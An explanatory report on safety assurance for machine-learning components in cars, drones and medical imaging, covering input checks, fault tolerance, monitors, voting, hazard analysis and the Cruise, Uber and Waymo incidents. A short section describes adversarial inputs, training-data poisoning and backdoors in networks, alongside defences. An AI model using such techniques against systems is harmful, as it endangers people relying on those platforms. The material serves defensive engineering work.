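Precision causes a more predictable difference. Developers may train a network with 32-bit numbers and run it on a chip that uses 8-bit ones. If the permitted weights are 0.01 apart, rounding changes each weight by up to 0.005. In a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs of about 1, random rounding errors would typically change the total by about 0.09, but errors that all had the same sign could change it by up to 5. Tests on the development computer are therefore weak evidence of how the network will behave in the car, and developers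 should repeat important tests on the chip that will run it.

### Worst-case execution time

A correct answer can arrive too late, so developers of safety software measure or calculate the worst-case execution time, the longest a program could take. COM2-2 covers this requirement, but meeting it depends heavily on hardware. A neural network's timing is usually easy to establish, but an attacker can craft inputs that greatly increase the resources some algorithms need. A language model's running time also depends on how much text it generates, so developers would need to cap the length of its output.

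The network may also share its chip with other programs to save space, weight and power. A pedestrian detector that takes 20 milliseconds when running alone might take much longer while another program is using the same memory. Some chips can switch between operating modes, and the Safety Critical Systems Club gives an example with 15. Developers therefore have to show that the detector will get enough resources in every permitted configuration, and that the chip starts in the right one and stays in it.

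## Architecture-level objectives for tolerating bad inputs and wrong outputs

A network that passes every test can still receive a frozen camera image or give a wrong answer once it is in use. Five architecture-level objectives require the platform to stay safe when such problems occur. The two-grade scheme from the computation level does not apply to these objectives, so developers have to decide for themselves how much evidence each one needs.

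| Objective | Wording | Example in a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| ARC1-1 | Failures of sub-systems that provide computation inputs are tolerated | A camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture |
| ARC1-2 | Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated | A car trained on clear roads meets deep snow |
| ARC1-3 | Faults and failures internal to the computation are tolerated | A graphics processor corrupts a calculation |
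| ARC1-4 | Adversarial attempts to disrupt the computation are tolerated | Someone alters a road sign so that the network misreads it |
| ARC1-5 | Incorrect computation outputs are tolerated | The detector misses a pedestrian in an ordinary scene |

### Failed sensors, unfamiliar conditions and attacks

An input can be bad because a sensor has failed, the platform has left its operational domain, or someone is attacking the system. The remedy depends on the cause. If one camera fails, a car may be able to switch to another. Switching doesn't help in deep snow, where the cameras may all be working properly. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so developers cannot treat attacks as random events with a known frequency.

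To meet ARC1-1, the architecture must first detect that a sensor has failed. Built-in tests can report a sensor's health at regular intervals or on request. A fault is harder to detect if the sensor's own software processes the readings first. For example, if an altimeter reports the average of its last ten readings and then starts reading zero, the first bad reading lowers the reported height by only a tenth.

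Once the architecture has detected a fault, the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests reusing the last good value, substituting a constant safe value, deriving a value from another sub-system, or treating the computation's output as incorrect. Not every response suits every sensor. If a drone is descending at 3 metres per second, its last good height reading will be 6 metres too high after two seconds. A constant height would also be wrong for most of the descent.

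### Why inconsistency is not distribution shift

ARC1-2 concerns whether the training data support a particular input, whereas distribution shift is a change in how often different inputs occur. Developers deliberately create such a shift when they add artificial examples of rare cases to the training data. If half the training scans are malignant but only 1% of scans in a screening programme are, each new scan may still closely resemble some of the training scans. The network can then process the new scan validly, although the probabilities it outputs may need the correction for label shift described earlier.

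A single input can also be unlike the training data when the overall distribution of inputs has barely changed. For example, if a technician sends one knee scan among 10,000 chest scans, a network trained on chest scans has no basis for diagnosing the knee.

Inputs may be inconsistent with the data because the data cover the operational domain poorly or because someone is using the platform outside that domain. The club addresses poor coverage in the computation-level objectives and focuses ARC1-2 on use outside the domain, though it accepts that the two causes can be hard to tell apart.

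### A box around the training data

The simplest check stores the minimum and maximum of each feature in the development data. It accepts a new input if every feature lies within its range. With two features, the ranges form a rectangle:

B = [min x₁, max x₁] × [min x₂, max x₂]

Suppose the landing drone's developers have six recordings of height (in metres) and airspeed (in metres per second): (0, 0), (0, 10), (10, 15), (40, 20), (80, 22) and (100, 25). The box accepts any height from 0 to 100 and any airspeed from 0 to 25, so it accepts a height of 90 with an airspeed of 5, although both recordings near that height have airspeeds above 20. A drone flying that slowly might be about to stall.

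A distance-based check measures how far an input lies from the nearest recording. Metres and metres per second are not comparable, so developers have to scale the features first, for instance by dividing each by its range:

d(h, v) = minᵢ √[((h − hᵢ)/100)² + ((v − vᵢ)/25)²]

No recording is more than 0.40 from its nearest neighbour, so 0.40 is a reasonable threshold. The table compares this check with the single box and with two smaller boxes that each cover three of the recordings.

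| New input | One box | Two boxes | Distance to nearest recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and slow (90, 5) | Accepts | Rejects | 0.69 |
| Slightly above the range (102, 25) | Rejects | Rejects | 0.02 |
| Ordinary approach (25, 17) | Accepts | Rejects | 0.17 |

Only the distance check gets all three right. Two boxes reject the slow drone that a single box let through, but they also reject an ordinary approach that falls between them. Developers could widen the boxes by a margin, but they would have to justify its size. The club also warns that repeated extensions could enlarge a box without limit.

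*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) puts boxes around a network's internal values. A box around raw images would be almost useless, because nearly every pixel is black in some training image and white in another. The method groups similar training images, builds a box for each group, and counts how many values fall outside the best-fitting box, which gives a score rather than a yes or no.

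### Distance checks and ensembles

The drone's distance check treats 4 metres of height as equal to 1 metre per second of airspeed, which may not reflect the danger. The Safety Critical Systems Club makes the same point in general terms: a short distance in one dimension may matter much more than a long one in another. The Mahalanobis distance partly deals with this by using the spread of the data:

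D(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average of the training samples in a class and Σ describes how their features vary together. In the drone's recordings airspeed rises with height, so a high, slow reading counts as distant even though each value is ordinary. The method works best when the samples form a roughly bell-shaped cloud. Nearest-neighbour checks don't need that assumption, but they have to keep a large set of training samples for comparison.

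An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Suppose five networks each estimate about a 60% chance that a scan shows cancer. For another scan, they estimate 95%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 15%. The average is again 60%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data don't determine the answer. An ensemble requires more computing than a single network, and its members may still give the same wrong answer.

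Developers could also train a separate classifier to recognise inconsistent inputs, using artificial examples of them. This classifier is also a learned component, so it needs its own assurance.

### How well the detectors work

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 23 detectors on everyday, medical and industrial images. The table gives the chance that a detector scores an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. PRISM, the paper's own method, combines internal values from many layers of the network.

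| Detector | Everyday images | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's highest output probability | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 86.0% | 75.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, improved version | 87.2% | 84.1% | 96.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance at several layers, tuned on unfamiliar images | 74.8% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

The network's own confidence is a poor guide on medical images, where the diagnosis application would need it. The detector tuned on unfamiliar images performs best on medical images but scores only 54.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A developer therefore cannot cite a good result from one field as evidence for another. Even PRISM makes many mistakes. When thresholds limited one kind of error (missing an unfamiliar image or flagging a familiar one) to 5%, the other kind averaged 23.7%.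 Most of these tests count an image as unfamiliar because it shows something the network never learned to classify, so they provide weaker evidence about a pedestrian in unfamiliar weather.

Detectors usually struggle most with unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. With ImageNet as the familiar set, the best method of Yahiaoui and colleagues scored 95.1% on very different images and 78.6% on similar ones. The nearest-neighbour method fell from 90.2% to 71.1%. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) used a model trained on images and text. With one kind of error limited to 5%, the other was 18% on a dataset of textures and 61% on a dataset of similar-looking objects.

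Ensembles help, but they are not clearly better than methods that need less computation. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that full ensembles separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than a single network did, while an imitation that needs less computation behaved much like a single network. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), doubling one ensemble from five members to ten raised its detection score only from 0.943 to 0.953 on photographs of house numbers. In *Courtroom Analogy* (2026), a single network with a specialised output scored 91.6 out of 100 on the same kind of photographs, compared with 84.8 for a five-member ensemble.

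After detecting an inconsistent input, the architecture can respond as it would to a failed sensor. The club also suggests replacing the input with the closest consistent one, but this can be dangerous. The recording closest to the slow drone is (80, 22), so the network would indicate that the drone was flying normally. Declaring the output invalid would be safer if the platform has something else to fall back on.

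For reinforcement learning, ARC1-2 also calls for a realistic simulator, as COM2-6 does. Some agents designed for changing environments can detect those changes, which may help.

### Faults inside the computation

ARC1-3 covers faults such as the bit flips described earlier, which can corrupt a result without any error message. One defence is to record the normal range of a network's intermediate values during training and raise an alarm when a value falls outside it. Another is to save checkpoints so the computation can return to a good state. In some image classifiers, random bit flips tend to produce one of a few classes, and the club suggests repeating any classification that gives one of them. That works if the flip was temporary, but a flip in a stored weight will affect the second run too.

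### Adversarial inputs, poisoned data and backdoors

An adversarial input is designed to make a network fail. In the best-known kind, the attacker makes changes too small for people to notice. A simplified model shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose a score is the weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only 0.01. Passing tests with random noise is therefore weak evidence that a network resists attack.

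Researchers often express this resistance as the radius r of a ball around a sample x, within which the answer stays the same:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Such a guarantee is useful, but it covers only inputs near the samples that developers checked, not larger changes such as a sticker on a road sign. The checks for unfamiliar inputs may not help either, since a slightly altered image can lie very close to a genuine one. In 2022 the Safety Critical Systems Club noted that researchers had done less work on detecting attacks during operation than on making networks resistant to them.

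ARC1-4 also covers attacks that happen before the platform enters service. An attacker may poison the training data by adding or altering examples, or tamper with a pre-trained network or a software library. Poisoning can create a backdoor like those described earlier for pre-trained models. Using trusted sources and configuration management reduces these risks, although traditional tools may not handle the volume of data and models well. Developers can protect files in transit. Some techniques are designed to find and remove backdoors in pre-trained networks.

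If attack code makes the software behave abnormally, the architecture may be able to reload a clean copy. Developers would have to protect that copy, show that the platform can do without the software during the reload, and keep false alarms rare. A car that reloads its pedestrian detector several times an hour would be dangerous even if nobody attacked it. The objective does not cover matters such as staff screening, which belong to ordinary security engineering.

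### A validity checker with a re-run

ARC1-5 covers outputs that are wrong even though all the inputs are fine. The club expects even the best learned components to make errors orders of magnitude more often than traditional safety-critical software. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) consider an unprotected learned component acceptable only where safety requirements are minimal.

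The club's first pattern adds a checker, written as conventional software, that either passes on or rejects each output of the computation. After a rejection, the computation runs again, with the same input if the computation involves randomness and with an adjusted input otherwise. The architecture also needs a limit on the number of attempts and a fallback for when it reaches that limit.

When a simple monitor checks a complex function, much of the assurance burden moves to the monitor. Under existing aviation practice, the monitor can take on Level A requirements while the function needs only Level C. This saves effort only if the monitor is much easier to assure than the function.

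A checker that is too strict can stop the car from doing its job. If it rejects any route that crosses the centre line, the car could never pass a parked lorry. Even with a low rate of false alarms, most rejections can be mistakes. If one route in 1,000 is bad, and the checker rejects 99% of bad routes and 1% of good ones, about ten of every eleven rejections will be mistakes. Loosening the checker would reduce these mistakes but let more bad routes through.

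Where developers place the checker also matters:

- **On the inputs.** The checker has to know which inputs the network handles badly.
- **On the outputs.** It needs a definition of a safe output, which is hard to write without knowing what the sensors saw.
- **On a separate sensor.** It could measure visibility, for example, and reject the network's answers in fog, but only if developers know which conditions cause trouble.

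Fenn and colleagues also warn against giving the checker inputs that the network's own software has pre-processed, because the pre-processing would then need the same high level of assurance as the checker.

Some architectures correct the output instead of rejecting it. One proposal enlarges the rectangle that a detector draws around each object, by a factor based on the detector's accuracy in training, so that the rectangle contains the whole object. Fenn and colleagues point out that this does not help when the detector misses an object, because there is no rectangle to enlarge.

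### Several computations with a vote

In the second pattern, several different computations process the same input in parallel, and a voter combines their answers. If three classifiers each misclassify 1% of scans, independently of one another, at least two will be wrong on about 0.03% of scans (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). Developers can claim this lower error rate without showing that any single classifier achieves it, but they have to show that the voter works and that the classifiers rarely fail together, since shared errors can remove most of the benefit.

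For object detectors, the voter might keep every object that any detector reports, those that at least half report, or only those that all report. The first rule misses the fewest pedestrians but passes on every false alarm. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give limits that hold whatever the rule:

share that all detectors get right ≤ reliability ≤ share that at least one gets right

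In a hypothetical example, two detectors process a scene containing a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Voting therefore finds one third of the objects if both detectors must agree and two thirds if one detection is enough, and no voting rule can recover the dog.

Engineers have known for decades that independent development does not guarantee independent failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. Ambiguities in a shared specification can cause such common failures, and shared training data may also cause them in learned components. The Safety Critical Systems Club doubts that channels that share much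 of their data would be diverse enough.

Recent evidence on language models is discouraging too:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.
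- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered 98.4% of the questions correctly. A majority vote of all 15 managed 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%.
- *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values. With one type of probe, two probes were wrong together on 8.4% of items when their models came from the same family and on 8.9% when they did not. Less accurate models inflated the second figure, and the correlation between errors was somewhat lower across families.

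These studies show that buying models from different suppliers is weak evidence that the models will fail independently. They cover language models answering questions, so a carmaker can't use their results to estimate how often its detectors will miss the same pedestrian. Developers need to measure shared errors on their own task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers a useful measure, which divides the improvement from voting by the improvement expected if failures were independent. If voting should reduce errors from 1% to 0.03% but reduces them only to 0.5%, it has delivered about half of the expected improvement.

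### A learned channel with a conventional backup

The third pattern runs a learned channel beside a conventional one. The learned channel performs better but may be unsafe, while the conventional channel, such as a program that slows the car to a stop, performs poorly but is meant to be always safe. A safety switch normally passes on the learned channel's output and changes to the conventional channel's when it detects danger. Engineers call this kind of arrangement run-time assurance.

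Here the assurance depends mostly on the conventional channel and the switch. The switch is difficult for the same reason as a validity checker, because it has to recognise a dangerous output. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the monitor in their templates into three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The developer has to justify that the three together are enough.

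A correct switch can still be too late. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v, can brake at a rate a, and the switch takes time t to act. It can stop before an obstacle at distance d only if

d ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

Travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, the switch must finish within 0.75 seconds. If it takes a full second, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

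The backup also has to be safe in the situation where it takes over. Stopping may be safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. If the switch often triggers unnecessarily, the platform will spend much of its time in the low-performance channel, and each change of control may itself be a hazard.

Fenn and colleagues say there is "compelling evidence" that run-time assurance works well in aviation, citing work from 2011. That work predates the widespread use of deep networks for perception, so it supports the general arrangement more than its use with such networks. For a switch and backup at Level A, they set out what current aviation processes would require:

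- The learned component must meet at least Level C, and developers can claim this reduction only once in the whole design.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned component, in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned component may cause the monitor to fail.

Separating the two channels could satisfy the last requirement, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether the other two can be met for a learned component. The prospects are better where developers can specify the switching rule precisely, because they may then be able to verify it formally, even if a neural network implements it.

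## Platform-level objectives for safe behaviour

A monitor or safety switch can protect a platform only if engineers have decided which behaviour counts as dangerous. They make that decision at the platform level, where the objectives also cover the objects, people and surroundings that a platform encounters. The table leaves out PLT1-1, on justifying the use of machine learning, and PLT1-6, on monitoring in use.

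| Objective | What the developer must show | Example in a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| PLT1-2 | A definition of acceptably safe behaviour | Rules for when the car may move after a crash |
| PLT1-4 | Safe behaviour despite faults, failures and foreseeable misuse | A wheel comes off |
| PLT1-5 | Verification of the platform's behaviour | Tests in simulation, on closed roads and in traffic |
| PLT2-1 | Knowledge of the interacting items that affect safety | Workshop equipment puts the car in a maintenance mode |
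| PLT2-2 | Safe interactions when those items work as intended | Several cars of the same make meet at a junction |
| PLT2-3 | Safety when those items are missing or unreliable | The map server goes offline |
| PLT3-1 | Reasonable safety demands on people | A test driver has to watch the road for hours |
| PLT3-2 | Suitable interfaces for people | A pedestrian needs to know whether the car will stop |
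| PLT3-3 | Appropriate training for users and maintainers | A mechanic learns to calibrate a sensor |
| PLT3-4 | Protection against people who intend harm | Someone deliberately forces the car to swerve |
| PLT4-1 | Knowledge of the surroundings that affect safety | Roadworks close a lane |
| PLT4-2 | Continued awareness of those surroundings | The car notices the cones in time |

### Defining "acceptably safe"

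PLT1-2 sets no threshold for "acceptably safe". The Safety Critical Systems Club expects each developer to define the term for a particular platform in its operational domain. *The Safety of Autonomy* illustrates why the domain matters with a humanoid robot that would face different hazards in a retirement home than in a factory, even if it is physically identical in both.

An average accident rate is not enough to define safe behaviour. Suppose that human drivers seriously injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians, while a driverless fleet covering the same distance seriously injures 30 of each. The fleet causes 40% fewer serious injuries overall but injures 50% more pedestrians. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls this risk transfer and lists it with negligent driving among the problems that a net accident rate can hide.

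Developers therefore also need rules about behaviour. *The Safety of Autonomy* collects these in a "safe operating concept", an abstract description of how the system stays safe. For a car, it would include giving way to emergency services and coping with a sudden rainstorm. It also has to cover how the car enters and leaves its operational domain, because developers cannot assume the car will stay inside it. Handing control to a person when the car leaves may be impracticable or unethical, for instance if the only passenger is asleep.

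### Finding hazards with HAZOP and STPA

To write such rules, developers first need to know what could go wrong. In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), a team takes something the system is meant to do and applies a list of guide words to it, such as "no", "late" and "other than". The Safety Critical Systems Club advises teams to apply the words to what the whole platform does, such as a car stopping too late, rather than to a component, such as brakes that act too late. For a car that should stop for a pedestrian on a crossing, the results might include:

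| Guide word | What the car does | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | Does not stop | It hits the pedestrian |
| Early | Stops abruptly, far before the crossing | The car behind runs into it |
| Less | Stops too briefly | It moves off while the pedestrian is still crossing |
| Other than | Swerves instead of stopping | It hits a cyclist in the next lane |

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from losses that somebody wants to avoid. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls the platform, which commands they give and what feedback they receive. It then asks how each command could be unsafe. Take the command "pull over" after a collision:

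- **The controller does not give it.** The car stays in a fast lane and another vehicle hits it.
- **The controller gives it when it should not.** The car moves while somebody is underneath.
- **The controller gives it at the wrong time.** The car moves before its sensors have checked the surroundings.
- **The controller ends it too soon.** The car stops halfway across a cycle lane.

STPA suits many autonomous systems because they work by control and feedback, so it fits a car better than an application that only classifies scans. Both methods depend on the team's imagination, because a guide word can prompt someone to think of a person under the car but cannot guarantee that they will.

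### Situation coverage

The harm from a late stop also depends on where the car is and who is nearby. Since the contexts are so complex, *The Safety of Autonomy* considers it realistic to identify hazards only scenario by scenario, which raises the question of when the developer has examined enough scenarios. Situation coverage is one way of measuring this:

situation coverage = situations examined / situations on the list

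Suppose a developer lists six kinds of object ahead, four kinds of road, three kinds of weather and five conditions of the car itself. This gives 6 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 360 situations, and if the developer has examined 324 of them, they can report 90% coverage. But if the five conditions do not include "has just hit somebody", even 100% coverage would not show what the car does after a collision. An assessor should therefore examine the list of situations before considering the coverage figure.

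### Safe states and the Cruise collision

A safe state is a condition in which the platform can be left for a long time without unacceptable risk. Under PLT1-2, developers may need to define one or more safe states and work out how the platform can reach them. The obvious safe state for a car is to be stopped, though not in a fast lane or on a level crossing.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise told the American road safety regulator that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and therefore tried to leave the traffic lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the collision for Cruise, found that the pedestrian's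 legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software did not keep track of her.

Pulling over was a sensible general rule, since a car that blocks a lane is a hazard. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes state rules that now cover the reporting of immobilised vehicles. After a collision, however, the car was already close to a safe state, and pulling over moved it further from that state.

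A developer could write a better rule by comparing two risks. Let q be the probability that somebody is under or against the car, and r the probability that another vehicle will hit it if it stays put. If both outcomes would be equally harmful, the car should move only when

q < r

On a slow city street r might be 0.1%, so the car would have to be more than 99.9% certain that nobody was there. In a fast motorway lane r might be 5%, and the car could move with less certainty. The rule still depends on a good estimate of q, and Cruise's car had misunderstood what it hit. After any collision, a cautious developer would assume that somebody may be trapped until a separate sensor or a remote operator has shown otherwise.

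The objectives would have directed Cruise to the right subject, since PLT1-2 covers the safe state and how to reach it, and PLT1-4 covers behaviour after a failure. But Cruise had a defined response to collisions, so an assessor who only checked that one existed could have accepted it. To find the flaw, somebody had to consider a case in which the system misclassified a collision and a person was under the car. Cruise later lost its permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly.

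### Faults, failures and misuse

One question under PLT1-4 is how many simultaneous faults a platform should tolerate. In conventional systems, a human operator often deals with multiple faults, but when nobody is driving, the platform has to handle them itself.

Component failure rates help the developer decide how a car should respond to failures. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 drives ten hours a day and has two sensors, each of which fails on average once in 10,000 hours. Each kind of sensor will fail about three times a day across the fleet. If the failures are independent, both sensors will fail on the same car within the same hour only about once in nine years. The developer clearly has to design the car to tolerate single failures, but could argue that a double failure needs only a simple emergency stop.

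Weather can remove the independence between sensors. The Safety Critical Systems Club gives the example of fog, which may stop some of a car's sensors from working properly. The car is not immediately unsafe, but one further failure could make it so, even though its design includes spare sensors.

Developers can also write a minimum equipment list, which names the parts that must work for the platform to operate. If one of these parts fails while a car is driving, the car should go to a safe state, so it must always have enough working equipment to get there. The list should include ordinary mechanical parts. Of the 45 serious crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars that Understanding AI examined, the one that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault involved a detached wheel rather than a software error.

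Misuse is harder to define. The club suggests looking for attempts to make the platform break its own safety requirements, such as an owner trying to send a car outside its operational domain. This works only if the developer has written down what the platform should not do. Counting every attempt to override the autonomous system as misuse would be too broad, because sometimes the person is right. The Airbus pilots at Warsaw, for instance, needed the thrust reversers that the aircraft's software kept shut.

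### Interacting items

To meet PLT2-1, developers have to count training materials, technical manuals and the process for installing updates as interacting items, along with the things a platform encounters on the road. For example, a mechanic might put a car into maintenance mode and forget to switch it back. The control diagram from STPA can reveal such interactions. The club also suggests working through a list used by the British Ministry of Defence, which covers areas such as training, equipment, information and logistics.

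PLT2-2 applies when everything behaves as intended. Developers may know how one of their cars behaves but overlook what happens when several of them meet. If each car has ten possible manoeuvres, five cars have 10⁵ = 100,000 possible combinations. Developers can test only some of these and have to justify their selection.

If the cars all run the same software, they are likely to share its mistakes. Running two versions limits the number of cars that any one mistake affects, and a gradual release lets the developer find problems in a few cars first. However, some cars then keep older software with known faults. People may also be confused if two cars that look the same behave differently, especially if each car learns from its own experience.

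PLT2-3 covers items that are missing or unreliable. The resulting failure can be gradual. Suppose a car relies on regular messages from a control centre to correct for distribution shift. Missing one message may do no harm, but after some weeks without messages the car's performance could become unsafe. The developer can set a limit on how old the last message may be. The car would warn its operator as the message neared that limit and go to a safe state once the limit was reached.

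### Demands on people and the Uber collision

Some platforms are safe only if people do certain things, such as calibrating a sensor or taking control in an emergency. PLT3-1 requires these demands to be reasonable. A developer can use task analysis, which breaks a job into steps, to find every point where safety depends on a person. The developer can then compare each demand with data on how reliably people perform such tasks. A task for the general public should be easier than one for selected and trained staff.

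A fatal collision shows how a demand can look reasonable and still fail. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigated, reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
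|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg, but its software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised the danger, and a built-in delay of one second, meant to prevent false alarms, suppressed emergency braking |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert |

At about 39 miles per hour, the car travelled 3.5 metres in the last 0.2 seconds before impact. Nobody could have responded to the alert in time, so the operator had to notice the danger without help. She was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact.

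The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

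People generally find it difficult to supervise automated systems. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the monotony of supervising partly automated cars can lead to attention fatigue, and many drivers trust the technology too much.

Improving the automation can make its supervisor less attentive, which offsets some of the safety gain. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 5% of them, which gives one unprotected error every 20,000 miles. Engineers then improve the system so that it makes a dangerous error only every 10,000 miles. If the supervisor relaxes and now misses 30%, there is still an unprotected error about every 33,000 miles, so the tenfold improvement in the system makes unprotected errors only about 1.7 times rarer.

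A developer who cites a human supervisor as a safeguard should therefore measure how often supervisors miss errors during realistic shifts. Instructions and training are weak evidence on their own, since Uber's operator had training and company rules forbade her to use a phone. Shorter shifts, a second person or a camera that detects inattention would make it more reasonable to expect supervisors to catch errors.

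### Interfaces, training and attackers

The interfaces in PLT3-2 include a platform's movement as well as its screens and buttons. Pedestrians judge from a car's movement whether it will let them cross, so a car that creeps forward while waiting may mislead them. The Safety Critical Systems Club recommends walking through typical uses of a platform to find such interactions, including those with children and people who do not speak the local language. Developers also have to decide which information people must ask for and which they should always see. People should always see a warning that a car is about to leave its operational domain.

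PLT3-3 becomes harder to meet as updates accumulate. Ten updates might each change a car's braking too little to justify retraining its operators, but together they could make the operators' original training misleading. The club suggests either retraining people at fixed intervals, with a limit on how much the platform may change in between, or estimating the cumulative change and retraining when it passes a threshold. It warns that, to save money, companies may set the threshold too high.

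PLT3-4 covers both computer security and physical interference. Cyclists might position themselves to influence a car's path, and owners might modify a car to make it faster. A developer can ask a "red team" to invent attacks, then run them in a simulator and give the team the results before its next session. Simulation is useful because even experts may not be able to predict how a learned component will respond to an unusual attack.

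### The environment and Waymo's freeway incidents

For PLT4-1, the Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes the environment from the intended operational domain, since a platform may end up somewhere its developers did not intend. Developers can list what may be present, or assume that anything may be present except what they explicitly rule out. The list is easier to test against. Assuming that anything else may be present is safer if the list might be incomplete, but it gives developers more to prove.

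Under PLT4-2, the platform also has to keep track of what is actually there, what it will probably do and what it could do at worst. Developers can work out how early this information must arrive. With the stopping formula used earlier for safety switches, a car at 30 metres per second that takes half a second to react and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs

30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 3) = 165 metres

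The vehicle therefore has to recognise a closed lane at least 165 metres away, or brake harder and risk a collision from behind. If it is uncertain, it can slow down, which shortens this distance.

Two incidents tested these abilities in November 2026. On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them, an operation called a traffic break. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

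The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the United States. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

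The company had identified roadworks as a hazard, as the first half of PLT4-1 requires. Its cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, and KQED reports that restrictions and corrective action had followed. Whether the company had "understood" the hazard is much harder to judge, because the published facts do not show whether the cars missed the signs and cones or saw them and misjudged where they could drive. A detection failure would fall under PLT4-2, and a wrong decision based on correct information would fall under PLT1-2 or PLT1-5.

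The DMV's condition for lifting the ban is easier to test. Potter reports that Waymo must prove its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A developer could turn PLT4-1 into a similar claim for each element of the environment, with a required detection distance and success rate. The traffic break would still be difficult, because a car could detect every police vehicle but fail to recognise that the officers wanted it to stay behind them.

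### How many miles would verify a platform

PLT1-5 requires verification of the whole platform. The club suggests that, after the first tests in simulators and on closed roads, developers check how well the evidence covers the operational domain, the detection of objects and events, the car's manoeuvres and its handling of faults. A developer might prefer to drive the car until its record proves that it is safe, and the distance this would require can be calculated.

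The calculation used earlier for error-free test images also applies to miles. If every mile carries the same, independent probability p of a failure, a developer needs n failure-free miles to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, where

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step holds because ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

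Kalra and Paddock of the RAND research institute applied this kind of calculation to road deaths in 2016. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The required distance is therefore 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also reports. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

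That figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. If somebody does, the same confidence requires more miles, which the Poisson distribution for rare events gives:

| Deaths during the test | Number that replaces 3 in 3/p | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

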